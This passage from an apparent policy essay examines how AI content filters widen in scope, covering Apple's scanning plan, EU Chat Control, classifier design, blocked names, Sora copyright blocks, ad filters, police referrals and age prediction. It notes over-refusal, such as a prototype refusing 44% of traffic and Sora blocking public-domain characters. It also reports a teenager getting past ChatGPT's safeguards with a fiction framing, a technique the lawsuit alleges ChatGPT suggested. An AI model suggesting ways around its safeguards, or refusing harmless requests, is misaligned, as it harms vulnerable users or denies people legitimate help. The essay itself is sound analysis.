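In August 2021, Apple announced that it would look for child-abuse images by comparing hashes of known images with photos on customers' devices and in iCloud, its online storage service. Critics objected that the list could grow. The software would match hashes without identifying what the images showed, so a government could demand that Apple add a banned cartoon or a protest poster, and the same system would detect it. Apple promised to refuse any such demand. It then paused the plan and dropped it in late 2022.

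Sarah Gardner, the head of a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative, asked Apple in August 2023 to go ahead with its original scanning plan. Apple (2023) replied with much the same argument its critics had made earlier. Scanning for one type of content, it wrote, "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Apple had previously promised to refuse demands to widen the scanning, but it evidently no longer considered that promise a sufficient answer.

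The other reasons in Apple's letter were that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that similar systems elsewhere had caught innocent people who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies. The letter is evidence that Apple took the risk of a wider list seriously, but the system never ran, so nobody knows whether a government would have tried to widen the list.

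During the same period Apple expanded a different tool, Communication Safety, which it launched in December 2021. The tool offers help to children who receive or try to send messages containing nudity. By 2023 it also covered videos, file transfers and FaceTime video messages, and was on by default for all child accounts. This is also scope expansion, but the tool analyzes content on the device and Apple does not see it. Because only the child sees the results, a government would gain much less from widening this tool.

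### The European Union's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that included scanning encrypted messages. Opponents call it "Chat Control". In early December 2026, the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still negotiating it. They were due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, wrote that an agreement by then was far from certain.

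A temporary exception to EU privacy rules allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. Because it had an expiry date, politicians had to vote on it again, and in March 2026 Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026)). The exception lapsed on 3 April. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning anyway (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*). On 23 July the Council gave final approval to a replacement (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026)), which runs until April 2028.

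The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants compulsory scanning aimed at suspects and approved by a judge, as Rudl reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). One option under discussion is to adopt both. Konstantin Macher, a digital rights campaigner, told Reuter that adding targeted measures to mass surveillance was "of course no compromise".

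Encryption is also in dispute again. Negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, but a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would remove that explicit protection. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. Apple abandoned its own plan for on-device scanning four years ago.

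According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have also not settled whether voluntary scanning can extend to new abuse material and to grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Hash matching cannot find either, because it only detects copies of material already on a list. Companies would need classifiers that assess the content itself. The German Bar Association wants detection limited to known material.

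### Adding an entry and moving a boundary

This EU dispute is about the main difference between the older systems and an AI filter. A hash list grows one item at a time, and somebody must already have the item to add it. A classifier scores text nobody has seen before. Its boundary moves when the company rewrites a rule, changes the training examples or lowers the threshold, and none of these changes adds an entry that an outsider could identify. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, it changed how the filter treated a huge number of possible questions without listing any of them.

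Apple's worry about reconfiguration applies more strongly to classifiers. If a government adds a protest photo to a hash list, the software finds copies of that photo, but a classifier trained to recognise protests could also find protest photos taken later.

The contrast is not absolute, because perceptual hashing also has a threshold and the criteria for a list can drift, as they may at GIFCT. But people can still count the entries on a list. An inspector could read all 500 addresses on the IWF's list, and anyone can count the sites in Arnold's judgment and see who asked for each block.

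Cleanfeed's extension in Britain was probably more open than the typical extension of an AI filter will be. The studios needed BT's network, and BT had the money and the motive to fight them, so a judge had to answer its objections in public. An AI company can add a copyright category to its own filter without a court order, and nobody with BT's resources is there to object.

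## How a new purpose is added to a filter

An AI company that wants its filter to catch song lyrics as well as weapons recipes has to define the new category, produce training examples or a written policy, train or prompt a classifier, set a threshold, and decide what happens to flagged text. Adding a category took a lot of work with early filters, but with the newest design a paragraph of text can be enough.

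### The five steps and what they cost

A definition takes little more than the time to write it, but it is easy to write a poor one. A rule on lyrics needs to specify whether it covers two lines quoted in an essay, a parody, or a song old enough to be out of copyright. Published definitions are often much less detailed. Llama Guard is a family of free classifiers from Meta, and NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* gives the current version's whole definition of its intellectual property category: "Responses that may violate the intellectual property rights of any third party". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives deployers a version with "violates" instead of "may violate". Read literally, that wording limits the category to actual infringements and leaves out the doubtful cases that "may violate" covers.

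Preparing the examples usually takes the most labour. For the first Llama Guard, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took prompts from an existing Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write answers, some complying and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which normally looks for weaknesses in models, then labelled all 13,997 prompts and their answers. The set had 3,915 prompts about planning crimes but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

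A company may need only a few hundred examples to train a classifier. Google describes a hate speech classifier that had an F1 score of 0.80 after training on 200 examples and 0.84 after training on 800. F1 combines how much of the hate speech a classifier finds with how often it is right when it flags something, and a perfect score is 1.

Training a filter can require little hardware. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Deployers who rent Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* need no machine of their own and can train a custom category by supplying examples of what they want to block. According to Microsoft, South Australia's education department planned to use this feature for EdChat, its chatbot for schools.

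Setting a threshold properly requires a collection of harmless texts as well as harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds for a filter on chemical weapons. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and chose the one that caught the most harmful requests while keeping false positives below limits set in advance. On one set of ordinary conversations, for example, the filter could add no more than 0.5% to the false positive rate. A threshold may also need resetting later. OpenAI warns developers that they may have to recalibrate rules based on its moderation scores, because it keeps upgrading the model that produces the scores.

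The last step is to choose what happens when the filter flags something. In Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filter for deployers, every guardrail must have a message to show when it blocks a request or an answer, and AWS's *Create your guardrail* offers a default one. OpenAI advises developers to treat its filter's scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

A filter also costs money for as long as it runs. The chemical weapons classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety checks by a reasoning model took as much as 16% of total computing power in some of the company's launches. A company that already runs a filter has accepted most of this cost, so adding another category looks cheap.

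### Steps that a company can leave out

When a team adds a category to an existing filter, the pipeline, action and message are already in place. The steps that are easiest to skip concern harmless text: writing down what the new rule must allow, collecting harmless examples that resemble forbidden ones, and measuring false positives before the rule takes effect.

No one seems to have published a count of how often companies skip these steps, but the tools don't enforce them. AWS requires a guardrail to have at least one filter and a message, but customers don't have to use the test window it provides. IBM tells customers that criteria they write themselves "require testing", and leaves the testing to them.

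Anthropic's early work shows how much these steps can matter. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype that put resistance to attacks above almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. They then greatly expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training data more varied. On the same subject matter, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Because they made several changes at once, the effect of each one can't be determined from these figures.

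Harmless examples that resemble harmful text can also help a classifier find harmful text. OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", using a demographic group as the subject for hateful examples and an object such as "black blanket" for harmless ones. Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

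A new category may inherit the threshold and action of an older one, so a rule on lyrics could end up with the wide safety margin that a company chose for nerve agents.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

The Llama Guard models learn a list of categories from labelled examples. Each time the classifier runs, it receives the list and the conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", it adds a category code, such as S8 for intellectual property. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that developers can also use the probability that the model's first word is "unsafe" as a score and compare it with a threshold.

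These models learned a fixed set of categories in training, but a deployer can edit the list they are given, deleting a line to drop a category or writing one to add it. Inan and colleagues trained their model for this by deleting categories from the list at random. When they deleted the category that an example violated, they changed the example's label to "safe", which taught the model to judge only by the categories on the list it was given.

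An added line works to some extent, but less reliably than a category with its own training data. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset labelled under OpenAI's moderation policy. It scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four examples of each category. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856. However, OpenAI's categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content, were close to what Llama Guard had already learned, so the test is weak evidence of how well an added line would work for something as different as mentions of a competitor.

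Some categories are also a poor fit for the technique. According to NVIDIA's page, judging defamation, intellectual property or election claims may require up-to-date factual knowledge that the classifier lacks. For example, the classifier cannot reliably tell copied lyrics from original ones unless it learned the song in training.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the filter should block and allow. The chemical weapons example forbids purifying restricted chemicals but permits high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions and answers for each rule. Other steps translate and paraphrase them for variety, and the engineers train the classifier on the result and a large pool of harmless text.

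To add a category, a company writes new rules, generates new examples and retrains the filter. Sharma and colleagues present this flexibility as a way to respond to new threats, but the method is not limited to threats. A language model could just as easily write examples for a rule on song lyrics.

Changing a filter carefully still takes time. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and checked the retrained classifier before releasing it.

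One advantage of this design for scope is that the rules also cover what is permitted. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier built in a similar way, argues that a list of categories labels data without specifying where the boundary lies. The classifier's constitution names contexts that the filter has to leave alone, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. A company that adds a purpose this way has a natural place to write down the exceptions, although it could write little there.

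### Models that read any policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a pair of models that anyone can download. A developer gives either model a written policy and a text to judge, and the model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a decision. When the policy changes, the developer only has to edit the written version, whereas an older classifier has to be retrained because it infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples instead of reading it.

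OpenAI's examples go well beyond preventing harm. A gaming forum could find posts about cheating, and a review site could look for fake reviews. OpenAI says the model can also label content for purposes unrelated to safety. *PAM* (2025), a paper on training moderation filters, calls putting the policy in the prompt a "straightforward way" to extend such filters to broader goals. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes a similar model that can apply the rule "no financial advice" or stop a customer service bot from making small talk.

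A train company might already use a model of this kind to catch threats in its chatbot's conversations. If a manager decides that the bot shouldn't discuss rival coach services, an employee can add a paragraph to the policy. The rule can take effect the same day, without anyone collecting examples or training a model. The model processes slightly more text with each request, but the company has already paid for the rest of the system. The employee may also be able to use a ready-made policy instead of writing one. In March 2026 OpenAI published policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

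A new purpose is very easy to add to a filter but harder to apply accurately. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the two models with several policies at once, and they got 46.3% and 43.6% of the texts right. One wrong label under any policy made the whole answer wrong, so accuracy on each single policy must have been higher. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models.

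Running a reasoning model on every text is slow and expensive, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant texts and sends only those to its internal reasoning model. A large company that added an unrelated subject to such a system might need to train another small classifier for it.

The older designs required labelled data or a training run, which took time and money, so more than one person probably had to approve a new category. Someone who edits a written policy may need nobody else's approval. But a written policy is easier to inspect than thousands of labels, and a company could keep or publish every version. The model also writes out its reasoning, although OpenAI warns that this can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy.

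### How the lists grew before 2025

The categories on offer have increased in most of the main filters for developers, and not always in the same direction.

- Llama Guard had six categories in December 2023: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 13 for Llama Guard 3, taken from an outside list of AI hazards. They included defamation, elections, intellectual property, privacy and specialised advice.
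- OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores texts and images, had 11 categories in December 2023. It has since gained two, both for advice on committing illegal acts.
- Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety became generally available in October 2023, and a preview of a check for copyrighted text followed in November, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. In 2024 Microsoft previewed a groundedness check, which tests whether an answer is based on the documents the model was given.
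- Amazon's first preview of Bedrock Guardrails offered filters for harmful content and "denied topics", which are subjects a customer chooses to exclude, as described in Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI*.
- IBM's Granite Guardian covered answer quality from its first version. Padhi (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, lists groundedness and relevance checks alongside harmful content.

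OpenAI's endpoint grew without gaining a new purpose. IBM's filter had more than one purpose from the start, so its quality checks are not function creep. Azure is the clearest example of a filter that gained a different kind of purpose after release, and Microsoft announced each addition publicly.

### What the current filters offer

The table below sorts the current categories by purpose. The makers often give no reason for a category, in which case the table places it by what its definition covers. The details for Granite Guardian 4.1 come from Ollama, a site that distributes AI models, and its release date comes from LLM Reference.

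| Filter and date of list | Preventing harm | Meeting a legal duty | Protecting a commercial interest | Controlling quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, April 2025 (Meta) | Violent, non-violent and sex crimes; child exploitation; weapons of mass destruction; hate; self-harm; sexual content; specialised advice; false election information; abuse of code tools | Defamation; privacy; intellectual property | None | None |
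| OpenAI moderation endpoint, June 2026 (OpenAI) | 13 categories covering harassment, hate, illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence | None | None | None |
| Azure AI Content Safety, August 2026 (Microsoft) | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm; attacks on the model's instructions | Copyrighted text and code | None built in | Groundedness |
| Bedrock Guardrails, July 2026 (AWS) | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct; profanity; attacks on the model's instructions | Personal data; denied topics such as illegal investment advice; compliance rules | Competitor names | Groundedness; relevance to the question; logical rules, such as recommending only products in stock |
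| Granite Guardian 4.1, April 2026 (Ollama) | Social bias, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, general harm; attempts to get round safety rules | None | None | Groundedness; relevance of sources and answers; faulty calls to other software |

Some of these placements are debatable. A copyright check reduces a company's risk of being sued, but it also protects the income of publishers and musicians. A ban on specialised advice may protect a patient from a bad diagnosis or a company from a lawsuit. Detecting attacks on a model's instructions is in the harm column because AWS includes attempts to generate harmful content in its definition. But the same detector also helps prevent users from bypassing every other rule in the filter, including a rule about competitors.

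Three of the five products check quality, and three have categories for legal duties. Microsoft says groundedness detection improves the "reliability and factual accuracy" of answers, which is a quality purpose even though the product is called Content Safety. An invented drug dose could hurt someone, but the check would also flag a wrong opening time for a museum. IBM's documentation for an earlier version of Granite Guardian listed "evasiveness", meaning a failure to engage without a good reason, under harm. That category could flag some of the refusals that other categories cause.

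Only AWS mentions competitor names. Its word filter blocks exact words or phrases chosen by the customer, and AWS gives "competitor names, or other offensive words" as examples. This wording groups competitor names with offensive words. Exact matching is simple enough to need no classifier.

The commercial column is nearly empty, but the products can do more than it shows. Llama Guard, Azure, Bedrock and Granite Guardian all let customers write their own categories, which can cover a brand rule as easily as a rule about threats. Granite Guardian's custom criteria can also include formatting rules. OpenAI's documentation lists only 13 fixed categories for its endpoint, but a customer who wants to write their own could use gpt-oss-safeguard instead.

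Deployers do not necessarily switch on every available category, and the lists do not show how many use each one. In May 2026 UiPath, which sells office automation software, added Azure's intellectual property check to its product as an optional setting (UiPath, *May 2026*, 2026). A business that turns it on is openly choosing a documented category for its own product. Its customers may still not know about this, but it is much less like function creep than a provider widening a filter that every deployer has to accept.

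The table also leaves out the filters that providers run on their own models, such as Anthropic's on Claude Fable.

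## Who asks for the added purposes

Editing a written policy takes a company very little effort, but someone still has to want the new rule. People with legal claims, copyright owners, regulators, advertisers and governments have all asked AI companies for changes. Companies also add rules for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it limited help with building rival models. Most of these additions are easier to understand given that a company usually suffers far more when its filter misses a harm than when it blocks a harmless request.

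### What each kind of error costs the company

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), and the company banned the account without telling the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

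The automated system flagged the account, but human reviewers decided against calling the police. OpenAI nevertheless promised to change the automated system too. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use to detect possible violence.

A wrongly blocked user seldom causes this much trouble. If the filter refuses a pharmacy student's question about snake venom, she will probably rephrase it or open another chatbot. She loses a few minutes and has no reason to sue. The company may never find out, because its log records the blocked request but not whether it was harmless. Someone would have to read each blocked request to judge that.

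Suppose a lower threshold would prevent one lawsuit a year but wrongly stop 100,000 harmless questions. The users' combined loss might be larger than the cost of the lawsuit, but each user loses so little that nobody complains. An employee risks little by proposing the lower threshold but may later have to explain a death if they opposed it.

Companies will probably tend to widen filters further than is justified once all the benefits and harms are counted. This tendency should be weaker where customers complain loudly or where false positives cost the company money. Strict filters can still be right, since preventing a killing matters far more than saving someone a few minutes.

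Lawsuits can also prompt companies to promise changes quickly. In late August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI. A week later the company promised new guardrails by the end of the year for teenagers and people in emotional distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI had already said it was working on such improvements, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the decision.

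### Names that stopped ChatGPT mid-answer

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other such names, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that matches exact text without a classifier. The filter checked the model's output before the user saw it, and if it found a blocked name, the user got an error or the words "I'm unable to produce a response".

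At least two of the names belonged to people whom ChatGPT had defamed. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. He was the whistleblower in the case. TechSpot reported that OpenAI then added a filter on his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley and cited a Washington Post article in support.

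Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that Hood had settled with OpenAI out of court and that the problem affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models could still get the names, so OpenAI had evidently put the rule in its own product, not in the model.

The rule prevented the false claim about Hood, but it also prevented ChatGPT from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower, and it blocked answers about everyone else with his name. A filter that checked the content of each sentence could have allowed the true statements, but it would also have made mistakes, and one mistake about Hood could have revived the legal threat. Blocking the name was easy and certain to work, and the people it inconvenienced were unlikely to sue.

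Techdirt argues that OpenAI hard-coded the names to avoid nuisance legal threats. This fits what is known about Hood, but it is more of a guess for David Mayer, whose name ChatGPT could soon write again.

The blocked names do poorly on all three questions about scope expansion. OpenAI had not published the list or a reason for it, and *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the company would not explain. Avoiding a defamation claim is a different kind of purpose from preventing violence, although a false accusation also harms its victim. Nobody outside the company had a chance to object before the rule took effect. The case is small, but it is a good example of function creep if ChatGPT's output filter is considered a safety measure. OpenAI could answer that the filter was always meant to protect the company from legal trouble too.

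### Copyright owners and Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app, at the end of September 2025. At first, copyright owners had to object if they did not want their work to appear. They could not opt out of everything at once and had to submit separate requests to block particular characters or flag particular videos, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). Users made videos of SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform and of Pikachu on a grill.

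Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was opening itself up to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits". On 3 October Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control" over the use of their characters. Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* quotes him comparing this to Sora's existing opt-in rule for people's likenesses.

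Eight days after the launch, Sora was blocking requests for characters in the public domain. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* found that it would not make videos of Steamboat Willie or Winnie the Pooh. When the site's reporter requested Dracula in Paris, the app displayed a message that the request might violate its guardrails on "similarity to third-party content".

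That phrase covers much more than copyright infringement. The original Winnie the Pooh is out of copyright in the United States, but some of Disney's later versions are not, and a filter that looks for similarity may treat them alike. A more precise filter would have to distinguish the features of each version. Blocking them all was quicker, and the studios, not the user who wanted Dracula, might have sued OpenAI.

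Image generators face the same demand. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 and argued, among other things, that a company already able to block violence and nudity could also block their characters. The film studios had used a similar argument to get BT to block copyright infringement.

OpenAI was open about the new purpose of Sora's copyright filter. Altman announced the change, and users could tell from the refusal message roughly which rule had stopped them. "Function creep" is therefore a poor description. Still, copyright law had not changed between September and October, so OpenAI added the filter in response to pressure over a product it had chosen to release without one.

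### Regulators in Europe and China

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The copyright chapter is mostly about how companies collect training data. It also commits signatories to adopt appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms.

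A company could meet the first of those commitments by training its model not to recite books, by filtering its answers, or both. It is hard to say how many filters the code has changed. Microsoft's check for copyrighted text, for instance, is older than the code. But the code makes such a check harder to remove, because a company that drops it would need another way to keep its commitment.

China's rules cover many more subjects. In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, a document on the security of generative AI services. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

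- content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting subversion of the state as well as promoting terrorism;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets;
- infringement of other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields that need high standards, such as medicine.

This one list on "security" includes preventing harm, enforcing the law, protecting commercial interests and controlling quality. It also includes protecting the state from criticism, which the Western products' category lists do not. When DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Sometimes it began answering a political question and then deleted the answer, which suggests a separate check on the output.

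The Chinese standard is unusual in limiting how often a model may refuse. A company must have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything about China. Although the standard requires political censorship, it also makes companies count false positives, which the EU's copyright chapter does not require.

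Both documents state their purposes, and public bodies adopted them openly. The EU also made its Eurodac decisions openly, but the people affected had little say in them. Similarly, a Chinese user can read that the state requires a filter against subversion but has little prospect of changing the rule.

### Advertisers in ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling". Internal documents later projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test adverts in ChatGPT.

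The advertising system checks whether each conversation is suitable for adverts. If it classifies one as unsuitable, it withholds the advert without changing the answer. OpenAI says adverts run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers.

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November 2026, divides unsuitable conversations into two groups. "Brand unsafe" contexts might embarrass an advertiser. Safety filters commonly cover many of these, such as child abuse, terrorism and hacking, but the list also includes profanity, gambling, political campaigning and contentious social issues. "Sensitive user contexts" are conversations where an advert could feel intrusive, such as those about a user's grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. The policy does not specify whether the safety filters use the same classifiers.

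To keep an advert away from a lonely person, the system has to recognise loneliness, and that label would be just as useful to an advertiser trying to sell that person something. OpenAI's policy rules out this use, and the company says that it never gives conversations to advertisers and will prevent narrow targeting. Users have to rely on those promises, because the classification itself does not prevent the misuse.

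OpenAI has already narrowed the range of conversations it keeps free of adverts. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 9 February, it promised that adverts would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it ended the default exclusion of conversations that ask for medical, legal or financial advice, which its changelog called "a more precise approach". On the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, it now promises only to keep adverts away from "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics", having dropped "regulated" and changed "health" to "personal health".

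Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that the February announcement still contains the broader promise. The article also reports a July 2026 test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools. Adverts appeared on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts SE Ranking tried. These prompts were not accounts of somebody's illness, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its current rules.

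The advertising rules have a stated commercial purpose and a public changelog, which makes them more open than most filters. But a user who read only the launch announcement would be misinformed. The incentive is also different here, because when the system wrongly classifies a harmless question about dental insurance as sensitive, the user loses nothing and OpenAI loses the income from an advert. The company loosened this rule within about two months of launch.

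### When a flagged conversation goes to the police

A filter that looks for violent plans can block an answer, close an account or produce a lead for the police. OpenAI's published rules on such leads became firmer between 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the company sent conversations about plans to harm others to a small team of reviewers. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI said it "may" refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, citing the private nature of ChatGPT conversations.

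The Tumbler Ridge account did not meet OpenAI's criteria for referral in June 2025, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary wrote in a letter of 26 February 2026 that the criteria had since become "more flexible". A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the same account. According to the letter, the company had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting.

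The wording was firmer by April, when OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said that the company notifies the police if a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It also says that classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools first flag an account, then trained staff read the conversation in context, and a smaller number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation.

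On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no earlier figure and did not report how many cases led to charges. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for users' account content in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's own referrals are now a substantial part of what the police learn from ChatGPT.

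OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked part of the context that OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider.

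Other companies make referrals too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

Referring a person to the police differs in kind from refusing a request, even though protecting people from violence was always one of the filters' purposes. Refusing to help plan an attack limits what the model does, while a referral brings the state's attention to a person who may only have been talking. A false positive can then lead to a police visit or worse, so human review matters much more for referrals than for ordinary blocks. OpenAI has stated the purpose openly and was responding to a terrible failure, but it explained the more flexible criteria to the public only after adopting them and left out the results outsiders would need to judge them. It has promised a safety report every six months,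 starting in early 2027.

### Age estimates and identity checks

OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* lists some of the signals, including how old the account is, when the person uses it and what age they gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it applies teenage protections, which reduce content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play.

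An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can remove these protections by proving their age to Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode and disliked having to give more personal details to correct the mistake.

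The identity check is generally optional, since people can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections, but those protections now restrict more. On 30 October, OpenAI announced stricter limits on practical information about weapons for users it believes are under 18. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported that these limits apply even if a question "appears harmless". An adult hunter under the teenage protections may therefore be unable to get an answer about cleaning a rifle until he submits his face or passport for the identity check. Another new limit, on details of past mass attacks, applies to users of every age (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

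OpenAI also uses the age estimate to withhold adverts from accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. The same prediction was first used for sensitive content, then for advertising, and is now due to be used for questions about weapons. OpenAI announced each of these uses, and all three plausibly protect teenagers, so it is hard to call this function creep. The case does show that a company can give a filter new effects without a new category or threshold, by attaching another consequence to a score it already has.

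Rijo observed that OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates for age prediction in its upcoming safety reports. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell how many adults are in the hunter's position.

### Filters that companies loosened

Companies also narrow their filters, usually citing usefulness. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, for example. OpenAI also loosened its advertising rules in April 2026, with an obvious benefit to revenue.

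Age prediction was partly meant to allow looser rules for adults, since OpenAI does not need to apply teenage limits to everyone if it can identify teenagers. eWeek's *ChatGPT's New Age Detection System Includes 'Selfie' Verification* quotes OpenAI's announcement that the system lets the company "treat adults like adults". The system tightens the filter for some people and relaxes it for others, so an adult's experience depends on which group it puts them in.

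In February 2025 OpenAI eased its safeguards on role-play and fiction. Novelists had good reason to want this, and it fit the company's published principles for its models, which include "maximizing helpfulness and user freedom". Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, learned to get past the remaining safeguards by claiming he was writing a story. This consequence of the change may make companies more cautious.

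His parents allege in their lawsuit that ChatGPT itself suggested the technique. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025), an Ars Technica report reposted by Creative Collaboration, attributed the weakness partly to the February change. OpenAI acknowledged that its blocking could fail when "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The lawsuit identifies a person and a family affected by a false negative, but nobody has counted the writers whom the old rule wrongly refused.

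## Case study: the filters of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much wider filters than its earlier models had. By September it had changed the filters on Fable models four times, sometimes widening them and sometimes narrowing them. Anthropic explained most of these changes in public, so we can ask the three questions about scope expansion for each category: whether the company stated the purpose, whether the purpose was different in kind, and whether anyone openly decided on the expansion.

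### From a narrow bioweapons filter to four categories

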